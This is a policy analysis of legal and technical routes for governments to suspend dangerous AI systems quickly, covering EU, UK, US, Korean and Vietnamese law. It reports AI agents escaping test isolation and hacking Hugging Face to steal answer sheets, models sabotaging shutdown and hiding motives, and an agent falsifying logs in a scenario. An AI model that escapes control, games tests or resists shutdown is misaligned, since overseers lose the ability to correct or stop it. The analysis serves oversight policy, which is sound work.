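Article 79 covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act in time, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system on the national market.

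The 15 days are a maximum, so an authority could set a deadline of two hours, and the evaluation has no minimum length. In theory, all the steps could fit into one day, but an authority that starts with no file on the agent is unlikely to finish a credible evaluation that quickly. Other member states can object to the national measure within three months, or within 30 days if it concerns a practice the Act prohibits, but the measure applies in the meantime.

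Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, and most of the rules that a dangerous system might break do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws. The rules on prohibited practices already apply, and since 2 December 2026 they have included a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI also apply, but an agent that hacks into hospitals may comply with both sets of rules.

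Article 82 of the AI Act allows action against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A breach would be easier to find in the model than in the system, because providers of the most advanced models already have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Authorities can at least direct an Article 79 order at someone other than the provider. The Act's term "operator" includes importers, distributors and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work). If a Portuguese company resold the agent, an authority could order that company to stop. The AI Office can use the same procedure for systems it supervises, and can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the provider ignores an order.

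### Ordering others to restrict access

Article 14(4)(k) of the Market Surveillance Regulation is the closest EU product law comes to a national network block. It was written with dangerous goods sold online in mind, but Article 74 of the AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems. If no other effective means can eliminate a serious risk, the market surveillance authority can require that content about the product be removed from a website or app, or that users be shown a clear warning. If nobody complies, it can require online service providers to restrict access to the website or app, and ask other third parties to help.

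The risk has to be serious enough to require rapid intervention, and the authority has to assess it first. The authority does not appear to need proof that the system breaks the AI Act, so this power suits the hospital example better than Article 79 does. The Omnibus gave the AI Office every power in Article 14(4), and Article 75a lets the Office use them before opening an investigation.

The steps can fit into a day if officials set short deadlines:

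| Time on Tuesday | Step |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Officials decide that the agent must stop |
| 12:00 | They finish the risk assessment and order the company to put a warning on its website by 14:00 |
| 14:00 | The company has not responded |
| 16:00 | Officials order app stores and internet providers to restrict access |

The stores and providers would have 17 hours left before the 24-hour limit. This is feasible with some preparation, since Brazilian internet providers cut off X in about a day and those connected to Italy's anti-piracy system get 30 minutes. The 17 hours and the company's two-hour deadline are hypothetical, and a court might think two hours is too short for a company in another time zone. Before issuing a restriction for Portugal, the AI Office must also notify the Portuguese authority that it intends to do so, though it does not have to wait for a reply.

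Blocking could take longer than a day, because the regulation lets member states require their authorities to apply to a court instead of using these powers directly. The new fines in the Omnibus are for AI operators, so punishing an internet provider that refused to block the system would probably depend on national law. The block would also have the same gaps as any other: VPNs, shared addresses, and an agent already running on a server abroad.

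If some of the company's machines were in Portugal, AI Office inspectors could enter and seal the premises, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. The seal protects evidence during an inspection, and the machines inside can keep running.

### Data protection and the Digital Services Act

Portugal has a faster route under the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves unaffected. The AI Office's exclusive role therefore does not stop the Portuguese data protection authority from banning the processing of personal data, as Italy's did with DeepSeek. Portugal could also act alone because the company has no base in the EU.

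If the company had an office in another member state, such as Ireland, Portugal could use the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR. In exceptional circumstances, this procedure allows a national authority to adopt measures immediately on its own territory for up to three months. To make them permanent, the authority can ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an urgent decision within two weeks. A separate EU regulation on procedure in cross-border GDPR cases does not apply until April 2027.

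A ban on the provider would meet the same obstacle as Italy's, since the GDPR itself gives the authority no power over internet service providers. Article 58(6) allows member states to give their authorities additional powers, so Portugal could grant this one. Even without it, the authority could order Portuguese organisations to stop sending personal data to the agent, because they too are responsible for the data they handle. That could quickly stop much of the business use if officials know who the customers are. The authority could also act against a local company that hosts the system, as a processor of other people's data.

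The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows access to a service to be blocked, but the process is slow. Under Article 51(3), the national coordinator must first exhaust its other powers and require the service's management to submit an action plan. If serious harm continues and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the coordinator can ask a court to restrict access for four weeks. It must first give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. When the Commission starts the process against a very large platform under Article 82, the comment period is at least 14 working days.

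The Digital Services Act may not cover the AI system. The law applies to services that carry, store or help people find other people's content, and Italian regulators could not agree on whether DeepSeek's chatbot was such a service.

| Route | Who decides | What has to come first | Shortest lawful time | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission | A reason why the measure is necessary | Same day if urgent | The model's provider |
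| Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Commission | Urgent risk and apparent breach | Same day | The model's provider |
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority or AI Office | Evaluation, finding of breach, missed deadline | No minimum, but probably days or weeks | Provider, reseller or user organisation |
| Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 14(4)(k) | National authority, AI Office or court | Serious risk, no other effective means, an ignored order | Same day | App stores, internet providers and other online services |
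| GDPR, Articles 58 and 66 | Data protection authority | Breach or urgent need to protect people's data | Same day | Provider, host or user organisation |
| DSA, Article 51(3) | Court | Other powers exhausted, action plan, two weeks for comments | More than two weeks | Whoever the court orders |

Only the Market Surveillance Regulation could plausibly let officials cut off the general public's access within 24 hours without any action by the provider. The GDPR could let them do the same for organisations that obey Portuguese law. They could use both at once, and also use Article 93 in case the provider responds.

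### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The provider has to build it, and the people who oversee the system at the organisation using it may press it. Perez stresses that no public authority has any power over the button.

The rule requiring high-risk AI systems to have a stop button will also not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, if an authority ordered a company to stop using a foreign system that sorts job applications, the company could do so safely without the provider's help. The button would stop only that company's use, and an ordinary chatbot that does not count as high-risk would not need one.

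### Perez's survey, South Korea and Vietnam

In October 2026, Perez found binding stopping requirements in seven of forty instruments: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The count includes enacted laws that are not yet fully in force, such as the EU's rule on stop buttons. The other 33 instruments, which include company policies and technical standards, either do not mention stopping or make it voluntary.

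Of the seven, only the AI Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. California's act gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's labelling of AI-made content. None of the forty instruments covers the servers, chips or power supply that a system runs on, which are the parts a government can physically reach when the provider is abroad.

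Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was usually the legal authority to stop the system, while for physical harms and agents it was mostly the technical means. This is a rough classification of published reports, but it suggests that a new law alone would not have helped much in the hospital example.

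South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has the broadest emergency power of the three. Under Article 60(3), the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to, and the article sets no waiting period. The request can go to users of the technology as well as its developers and providers, so a minister could ask a Korean bank to switch off a foreign agent.

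Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. The government can also only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so the recipient of a request may be unable to obey quickly. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, also allows orders to stop or correct violations, but only after an investigation.

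Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly between companies and the state. Under Article 12, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a temporary suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first. For systems already running when the law took effect, Article 35 allows officials to request a suspension before any incident if there is a risk of serious harm. That rule lasts for the transition period, which is 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months elsewhere.

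Korea's AI act also requires large foreign companies without a Korean address to appoint a domestic agent. Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact point in the country, and a commercial presence or authorised representative if the system needs certification before use. A commercial presence is the most useful of these to a government that must act quickly, because it may include staff and property that officials can reach.

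## Shutdown powers proposed in Britain and the United States

None of the instruments in Perez's survey covers the hardware that AI systems run on. In 2026, British MPs proposed a clause that would have done so by letting a minister shut down a data centre, whoever owned the AI inside it. The British government rejected the idea and then proposed powers over foreign AI companies instead. In the United States, a bill in Congress and a set of recommendations in California would let officials order AI companies themselves to stop. This approach suits the United States because most of the leading AI companies are based there.

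### The last-resort clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to protect British services such as health, energy and drinking water from cyberattack. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding new clause 12 (NC12) to the bill, with the support of 11 Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed the clause, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

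Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that give a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

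This trigger might not cover a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, because the model could endanger many lives without compromising any network. The clause also covers only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the power would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but a model still in development might not be available to anyone outside the company. A criminal group's private agent might fall outside the clause for the same reason.

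NC12 is stronger on preparation. Ministers would have to require data centres that run AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide a secure channel for receiving one, and hold regular emergency exercises. The equipment could include switches that also disconnect backup power. The secure channel would avoid the delays of serving an order formally. After a shutdown, the data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening.

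The order would go to the data centre's operator, so the minister would not need the AI company to do anything. Failing to meet the requirements on equipment, channels, exercises and similar matters would be an offence. If the operator committed that offence, or seemed about to, officials could close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. The clause does not explicitly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order, though regulations could add that. Regulations would also need to set a deadline for obeying the order, since the clause contains none.

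The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the measures and order compensation. Computer Weekly writes that operators would receive as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown, but the text requires written notice only of action that officials have already taken. It also gives operators a right to go to the High Court over the use of force, but not over the original order. Operators would therefore have a reason to wait for the police, because one that refused the order could ask for compensation under the clause, while one that obeyed at once would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

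### The rejection and the October clause

The House of Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June, and the Bill later went to the House of Lords. In early September, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The other half, according to the article, is British firms' reliance on foreign technology, which a shutdown power would not reduce. On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*.

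A month later, the minister for AI told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that when agents act beyond their instructions, the government must be able to establish what went wrong and contain the risks. Officials were developing a plan for such incidents with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Containing an agent will sometimes mean stopping it. If its operator refuses, the plan will need a legal power to compel someone else to stop it, the power the peers had asked for.

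On 19 October the government proposed its own addition to the Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She writes that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The clause could cover a foreign company as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company or data centre used its model. This could apply to open-weight models too.

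None of these powers stops a running system. The clause would extend British law to companies abroad but would not give British officials the power to enforce it there, and a sanction would take much longer than a day to have any effect. NC12 would have given officials no authority over foreign developers, but it would have let them switch off machines in Britain. A minister could use inspections and tests under the clause to find out which systems were dangerous and where they ran, then use NC12 to stop the ones in Britain.

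Another measure might be more useful against a foreign supplier. In August the government floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026). British hospitals and power companies would have to obey the ban wherever the vendor was. They could still use what they had already bought, though, so an emergency version would have to cover use as well.

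Smith also objects to how quickly the government acted. The Bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, so she expected Monday 26 October, a week after the clause appeared, to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. She has a point, since ministers had been considering AI measures for the Bill for weeks and could have published a draft earlier. Even if the Bill passed, much of the detail would still have to be settled through secondary legislation and consultation with industry.

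Her other concern is access to AI models. Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, and she cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Routine inspections might lengthen these delays. A power that ministers could use only in a catastrophe would probably have less effect on when companies launch their models.

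### When stopping a system in one country helps

NC12 concerned particular data centres and systems, not AI as a technology, which the Cabinet Office rightly said Britain cannot turn off. A more serious difficulty is that if Britain shuts down the copies of a system on its territory, the company can serve users from other countries, or an agent can continue its work from there. How much this matters depends on where the harm comes from.

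| Danger | Does stopping the system in Britain help? |
|---|---|
| British hospitals use a model that has begun to give dangerous advice | Yes, because the hospitals can stop using it wherever it runs |
| An agent abroad misuses its access to British mailboxes or bank accounts | Yes, if the mail providers and banks cancel its credentials |
| An agent in a British data centre attacks other computers | Yes, until somebody restarts it abroad or it copies itself |
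| Someone in Britain uses a foreign chatbot to prepare an attack | Partly, because a block will not stop a person with a VPN or an open-weight model |
| An agent abroad attacks British hospitals over the internet | Very little, because the hospitals have to defend or disconnect themselves |

Displacement matters least for systems that customers run themselves, because a parent company cannot move them abroad. A reseller with British customers and staff could send those customers' requests to another country, but it would risk penalties in Britain.

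When the parent company runs the system in Britain itself, the effect of shutting down its British data centre depends on whether the company is defiant or just slow to respond. A defiant company can redirect its users to servers abroad within minutes, so the government would also need network blocks. If nobody can reach the company on a Sunday night, it may not have decided what to do yet. Its software might still redirect users automatically, but the shutdown would stop an agent that was breaking into hospitals from the British data centre, and the company's engineers might well decide on Monday not to restart it.

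An agent might also move without anyone's help. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the means of switching them off. A national shutdown would then have to happen before the agent escapes, but NC12 requires evidence of a compromise before a minister can act, which may be too late if the agent spreads quickly.

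NC12 would not stop a system that runs only abroad, because there would be no British data centre to close. A government could still deal with the first two dangers in the table by giving orders to hospitals, mail providers and banks. Displacement is therefore a reason to give ministers powers over users and intermediaries in addition to, rather than instead of, the power to stop an agent running in a British data centre.

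Even a successful shutdown can cause harm. A hospital that uses the model to read scans would need another way to read them the same day. Neither the displacement argument nor NC12 deals with this, though the exercises NC12 requires might reveal which services depend on a given data centre.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its AI agents had got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during testing. They then exploited vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). The agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities, and Semafor reports that they broke in to get the answer sheets. No human had directed them to, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

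OpenAI's main problem seems to have been noticing what the agents were doing, since it says its present monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach. Once it knew, it had every reason to stop them. The incident is therefore a good argument for making developers monitor their agents and keep a working means of stopping them. It is a weaker argument for letting officials order a stop, and it provides little evidence about cases where a foreign company refuses such an order.

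On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would do both. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off particular users or accounts, and shut the whole system down.

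The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
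- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

An imminent danger is not enough under this wording, although concealment or loss of control could allow an order before anyone was hurt.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, and officials would have replied that the bill's definition of such testing requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The published draft is dated 13 July, so its drafters probably did not yet know about the intrusion. They could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

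The bill sets no deadline in hours. Companies must confirm "as soon as practicable" that they have carried out an order, and officials then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's operating data. Companies must also preserve the model weights so the service could return later. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $20 million a day. That is roughly 15 times what the smallest company the bill covers earns from the technology, about $1.4 million a day. But the secretary can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so a company would face only the threat of a fine in the first 24 hours.

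The definition does not require a covered company to be American, so a foreign firm with enough revenue could receive an order. The remedies against it are fines and a lawsuit in an American court. The bill lets officials investigate abroad only as far as other applicable law permits. It does not let them order internet providers or app stores to act in the company's place.

Cloud resellers may be an exception, because the definition includes firms that operate someone else's model and offer it as a hosted service. The secretary might therefore be able to order an American cloud provider to stop a Chinese model in its data centres, if the provider earns at least $500 million from that technology. Open-weight models may fall outside the bill more often, since their developers earn little when other people run copies of them. The secretary could widen the definitions in annual updates and would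 have to consider how developers release their weights.

Besides the House bill, Feldgoise and colleagues point to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and legislation from Representative Kean. They note that some of the recent proposals would authorize officials to order a shutdown. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

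### California's order and recommendations

California is closer to the companies than any foreign government, with 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order asked a state agency to report by 16 November on whether certain changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. These included requiring a kill switch in the most advanced models, which independent organisations would test on an ongoing basis. The order itself created no power to shut anything down. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was reviving part of a bill he had vetoed in 2024.

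The recommendations of 18 November went further, with a panel of four experts proposing that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This proposal comes closest among the American ones to assuming that the owner will not cooperate. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

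The panel wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, while Lieu's bill would keep the 15 days. Even 48 hours could leave officials uninformed for two days before a 24-hour limit on their own action began.

Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026. A Californian law could let the state stop a system worldwide, as the US government did with Fable, if the developer's control plane is in California. The state would depend on local intermediaries, as other governments do, to act against a company in Hangzhou with nothing in California.

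| | NC12 in Britain | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | A secretary of state | The secretary of homeland security | State officials |
| On what evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | A dangerous system that the company refuses to contain |
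| Who must obey | Data centre operator | Large AI company, possibly a reseller | AI company |
| How fast | No deadline, but equipment and a secure channel are ready in advance | No deadline in hours | Immediately |
| Review | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court if officials use force | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court | For the legislature to decide |
| Effect on a foreign operator | Stops its machines in British data centres | Covers it on paper, but relies on fines and lawsuits | Probably depends on staff, property or suppliers in the state |

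### Review and the risk of abuse

A government that can shut down an AI service might use the power against a company it dislikes or one whose chatbot gives politically awkward answers. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry about TikTok's kill switch.

Lieu's bill limits this danger by listing the grounds for an order and requiring the response to be proportionate. But its definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any unintended goal, with no minimum level of harm. A shopping agent that started steering customers towards expensive products on its own might qualify, even though nobody was in danger. A court might find a full shutdown disproportionate, but the service would be offline until the court decided.

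A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, while the order remained in force. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The official who issued a mistaken order would therefore have the first chance to correct it. The company could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and the order would have no expiry date.

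The sponsors answer mainly that somebody must be able to act. Lieu said that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", and Moran said that humans must keep the ability to control the technology they build (*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). Process matters because, without a suitable statute, officials can fall back on export control, as they did against Anthropic in June. A statute that specifies the incidents, the official and the court would protect companies better. The bill's own process still has gaps, but Congress could close them without slowing the first order. For example, it could make every order lapse after a week unless a judge extended it.

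A shutdown order is harder to dismiss as political if it rests on an independent finding. California's panel wants the state to license the auditors who test AI models and to consider assigning them to companies. Companies now choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. If the state assigns auditors, they may feel pressure from the state instead, so the licensing body would need some independence from the officials who can order a shutdown.

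NC12 has better political safeguards than Lieu's bill. A British minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within a week, whereas the American secretary would have to report to Congress but with no deadline. The possibility of compensation would also give a minister a reason to avoid shutting down an entire building when shutting down one tenant's machines would be enough.

Both proposals provide less for the people who use the systems. Lieu's bill would require companies to notify users of an order where practicable, but only the company could appeal. NC12 also directs its notices to the operator or provider. A hospital that lost a model it relied on would have to find another legal route, as Legion LegalTech did when it sued over the loss of Fable. The emergency might well be over before a court heard the case.

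## What the cases require of a government, and how suspensions fail

The shutdown powers proposed in Britain and the United States are untested, so the best evidence on suspension comes from governments that used other laws. Of the seven cases in the table, six concern online services and one, the Dutch dispute over Nexperia, concerns control of a chip maker.

| Case | Lever | Who carried it out | Parent company | Time from order to effect | Residual access | Harm to others | How service resumed |
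|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US, 2026 | Export-control order | Anthropic, then resellers | Complied under protest | About 4 h 40 min | Apparently none | Users worldwide lost both models | After 19 days, once officials accepted new safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Privacy order | Nobody; DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app | Denied that the law applied | No effect after ten months | Website, installed apps, private copies | Little | It never stopped |
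| X, Brazil, 2024 | Network block | Internet providers | Refused and closed its office | About a day | VPNs; Starlink customers until day 4; many users for about a day after X changed networks | Millions lost a public forum before an election | After 39 days, once X had obeyed and paid its fines |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Network block | Internet providers | Negotiated | Hours not published | VPNs and probably Grok inside X | Lawful users lost the chatbot | After two to three weeks, following promises by X |
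| Piracy Shield, Italy, since 2024 | Automated network blocks | Internet providers | Pirates moved to new addresses | 30 minutes at most, by law | Other resolvers, new addresses | Unrelated sites went down, including Google Drive | Often never; old entries stayed on the list |
| TikTok, US, 2025 | Liability for app stores and hosts | TikTok, Apple and Google | Switched the service off itself | 270 days, fixed by law | Not known | Users went without updates for weeks | Within a day; in the app stores after 25 days |
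| Nexperia, Netherlands, 2025 | Ministerial order and court measures | Directors and court-appointed officials | Resisted | About a day for the court | Chinese plant stayed out of reach | Chip shortages | Minister suspended his order after 50 days; court measures remain |

Brazil came closest to a reversible stop within 24 hours without the parent company's help, but it had weeks of warning, and the figure of "about a day" is based on dates, not hours. No government in the seven cases achieved such a stop against an AI system whose owner was determined to keep it running.

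Italy's two results differ mainly because a statute required internet providers to block football streams, while no statute required them to block DeepSeek. The fastest measures, the American order and Piracy Shield, also hurt many bystanders.

### What the law has to settle

The trigger for a suspension should be a danger that officials can establish themselves. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found only two risk triggers that do not depend on the regulated company's judgement: South Korea's rule on imminent harm and Vietnam's transitional rule for existing systems. The others rely on the company's own assessment or on a breach that somebody has already detected, so they are little use if the company isn't answering. But a low threshold invites abuse, so a reasonable test would require serious and imminent harm in the country, written reasons, and a finding that a narrower measure would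 not be enough.

One named official should decide whether to suspend a system, with a deputy for nights and holidays. An American executive order of June 2026 divided AI security tasks among five officials without naming a lead. When the government stopped Anthropic's models, the order came from the commerce secretary, who was not one of the five. Perez's claim that none of the five was involved seems too strong, because the Korean outlet Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, places two of them, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, at an emergency meeting about the models.

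People who notice a danger also need a way to reach the decision-maker. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California's rules gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of a unit order one. An AI law could similarly let hospitals and banks report directly to the official's duty office.

The official then needs power over intermediaries, which the Italian data protection authority lacked. Voluntary help can work, but it is unreliable. After the Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Perez quotes one participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would extend emergency orders to computing providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to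 its tools. For a foreign-owned system, the law should also cover internet providers, app stores, delivery networks, and the mail and payment firms that can cancel an agent's credentials. It should protect all of them from lawsuits by the parent company for obeying.

A government has to be able to reach these firms at any hour. Washington made its demand to Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, and Indonesia blocked Grok on a Saturday. An order should take effect when officials send or publish it, to avoid a delay like Italy's with DeepSeek. It should also be in writing from the start, so that the deadline is clear. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials had phoned the company and given it 90 minutes, whereas Digital Today reports a request to withdraw the models within 24 hours.

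Courts should review the order promptly while it remains in force. The AI commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, dismisses the alleged jailbreak behind the June order, but still thinks the White House needs the power to demand a model's withdrawal and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. That is a good reason to let officials act first and make them justify themselves soon afterwards. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order for up to 60 days when a lawsuit is impracticable. Sixty days would be too long for an AI service that hospitals use. Brazil's court reviewed the block on X within three days.

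Compensation is harder to design. If the state pays for all losses, ministers may hesitate in a real emergency, and a company could profit from having sold a dangerous product. If it pays nothing, officials have less reason to avoid harming bystanders such as the Italian car mechanic whose website Piracy Shield blocked. The state could compensate bystanders for mistakes and cover the costs of intermediaries that obey, but pay the parent company only if a court finds the order unjustified. Firms that obey at once should receive at least as much as those that wait for the police. The British amendment NC12 does not ensure this.

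The order should also state what must happen before service resumes and who certifies that it has happened. Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return or on what evidence. Moraes set such conditions for X at the start, so the company knew what it had to do. Intermediaries also need a written release. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until they had one.

### What engineers have to prepare

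Most of the technical requirements involve work that officials and companies must finish before an emergency:

- An inventory should list where the system runs and what it depends on, including resellers, delivery networks and products that contain it. X evaded its block by moving to Cloudflare's network, and Grok was available inside X as well as on its own website.
- Each intermediary needs a contact who can act at any hour. According to Digital Today, it took American officials about 1 hour 15 minutes to get Anthropic's chief executive on the phone, although the company was in their own country.
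- Recipients must be able to authenticate an order. Providers in Italy act on Piracy Shield's tickets automatically, so an intruder on the platform could cut off an essential service.
- Local staff need controls that the parent company cannot reverse, such as circuit breakers, administrator accounts or expiring keys. Brazil, which had only network blocks, had nothing of the kind.
- Essential users need a fallback. British hospitals were piloting Fable when it went offline, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and even for early adopters without technical training.
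- Investigators need records of what the system did. Early accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion described a single system that had strayed. Later investigations, which Perez cites, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The AI agent, like the companies around it, has to verify who is giving it orders. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys anyone who sounds official is easy to stop, but an impostor can also take control of it.

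Other agents may resist. In experiments that Perez reviews, some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when researchers had explicitly told them to allow shutdown. Putting that instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's messages, generally made resistance more likely. These tests were artificial, and the rate in a set of more realistic scenarios was about 16%. But a government still cannot rely on the agent to carry out a suspension order.

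The controls therefore have to be outside the model. A model can only request that an email be sent, and a separate, ordinary program sends it. An engineer can stop that program by revoking its credentials or closing its account, whatever the model writes. Stopping the model alone is not enough, because the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If engineers stop only the program's server, somebody can start the program again elsewhere.

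Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the system quickly. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs, and in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, the agent has been giving its operator false logs. Continuous copies on a machine the agent cannot reach would solve both problems. If no such copies exist, engineers could disconnect the network first and save the machine's memory before switching it off.

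A fallback can provide less than the service it replaces. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or supply water. He adds that the supervising authority needs its own plan for working without the systems it may order stopped. If its staff use the suspended model to draft orders or read logs, they could lose it when they need it to manage the suspension.

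### A 24-hour budget

The time budget below starts when the official decides to suspend the system and ends when tests confirm that it has stopped. It assumes that the inventory, contacts and draft orders already exist.

| Step | Time allowed | Finished at hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose measures and check who depends on the system | 1 h 30 min | 1:30 | Assumption |
| Complete and sign the orders | 4 h 30 min | 6:00 | Measured: 4 h 21 min from Washington's phone demand to its written order |
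| Deliver and authenticate the orders | 1 h | 7:00 | Assumption |
| Intermediaries cut access and cancel agents' credentials | 6 h | 13:00 | Partly measured: 5 h 43 min from the US order to Notion's notice |
| Test from several networks | 2 h | 15:00 | Assumption |
| Close the gaps | 6 h | 21:00 | Assumption |
| Test again and confirm | 1 h | 22:00 | Assumption |
| Reserve | 2 h | 24:00 | Assumption |

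The two measured times are rough guides. Washington spent part of its 4 hours 21 minutes waiting for Anthropic's deadline to pass, so a prepared government could probably sign faster. The Notion figure assumes that the company's status page used UTC. Notion was also following Anthropic's withdrawal, so an intermediary whose supplier wants to keep the service running might take longer.

Internet providers are the most likely to push the suspension past 24 hours. If they took the full 24 hours that Brazil's regulator had, they would finish at hour 31, and the block would still need testing. Providers connected to a system like Piracy Shield could finish seven and a half hours in. Closing gaps in the block may also take longer than six hours, since Brazil needed about a day to block X again after X moved to Cloudflare.

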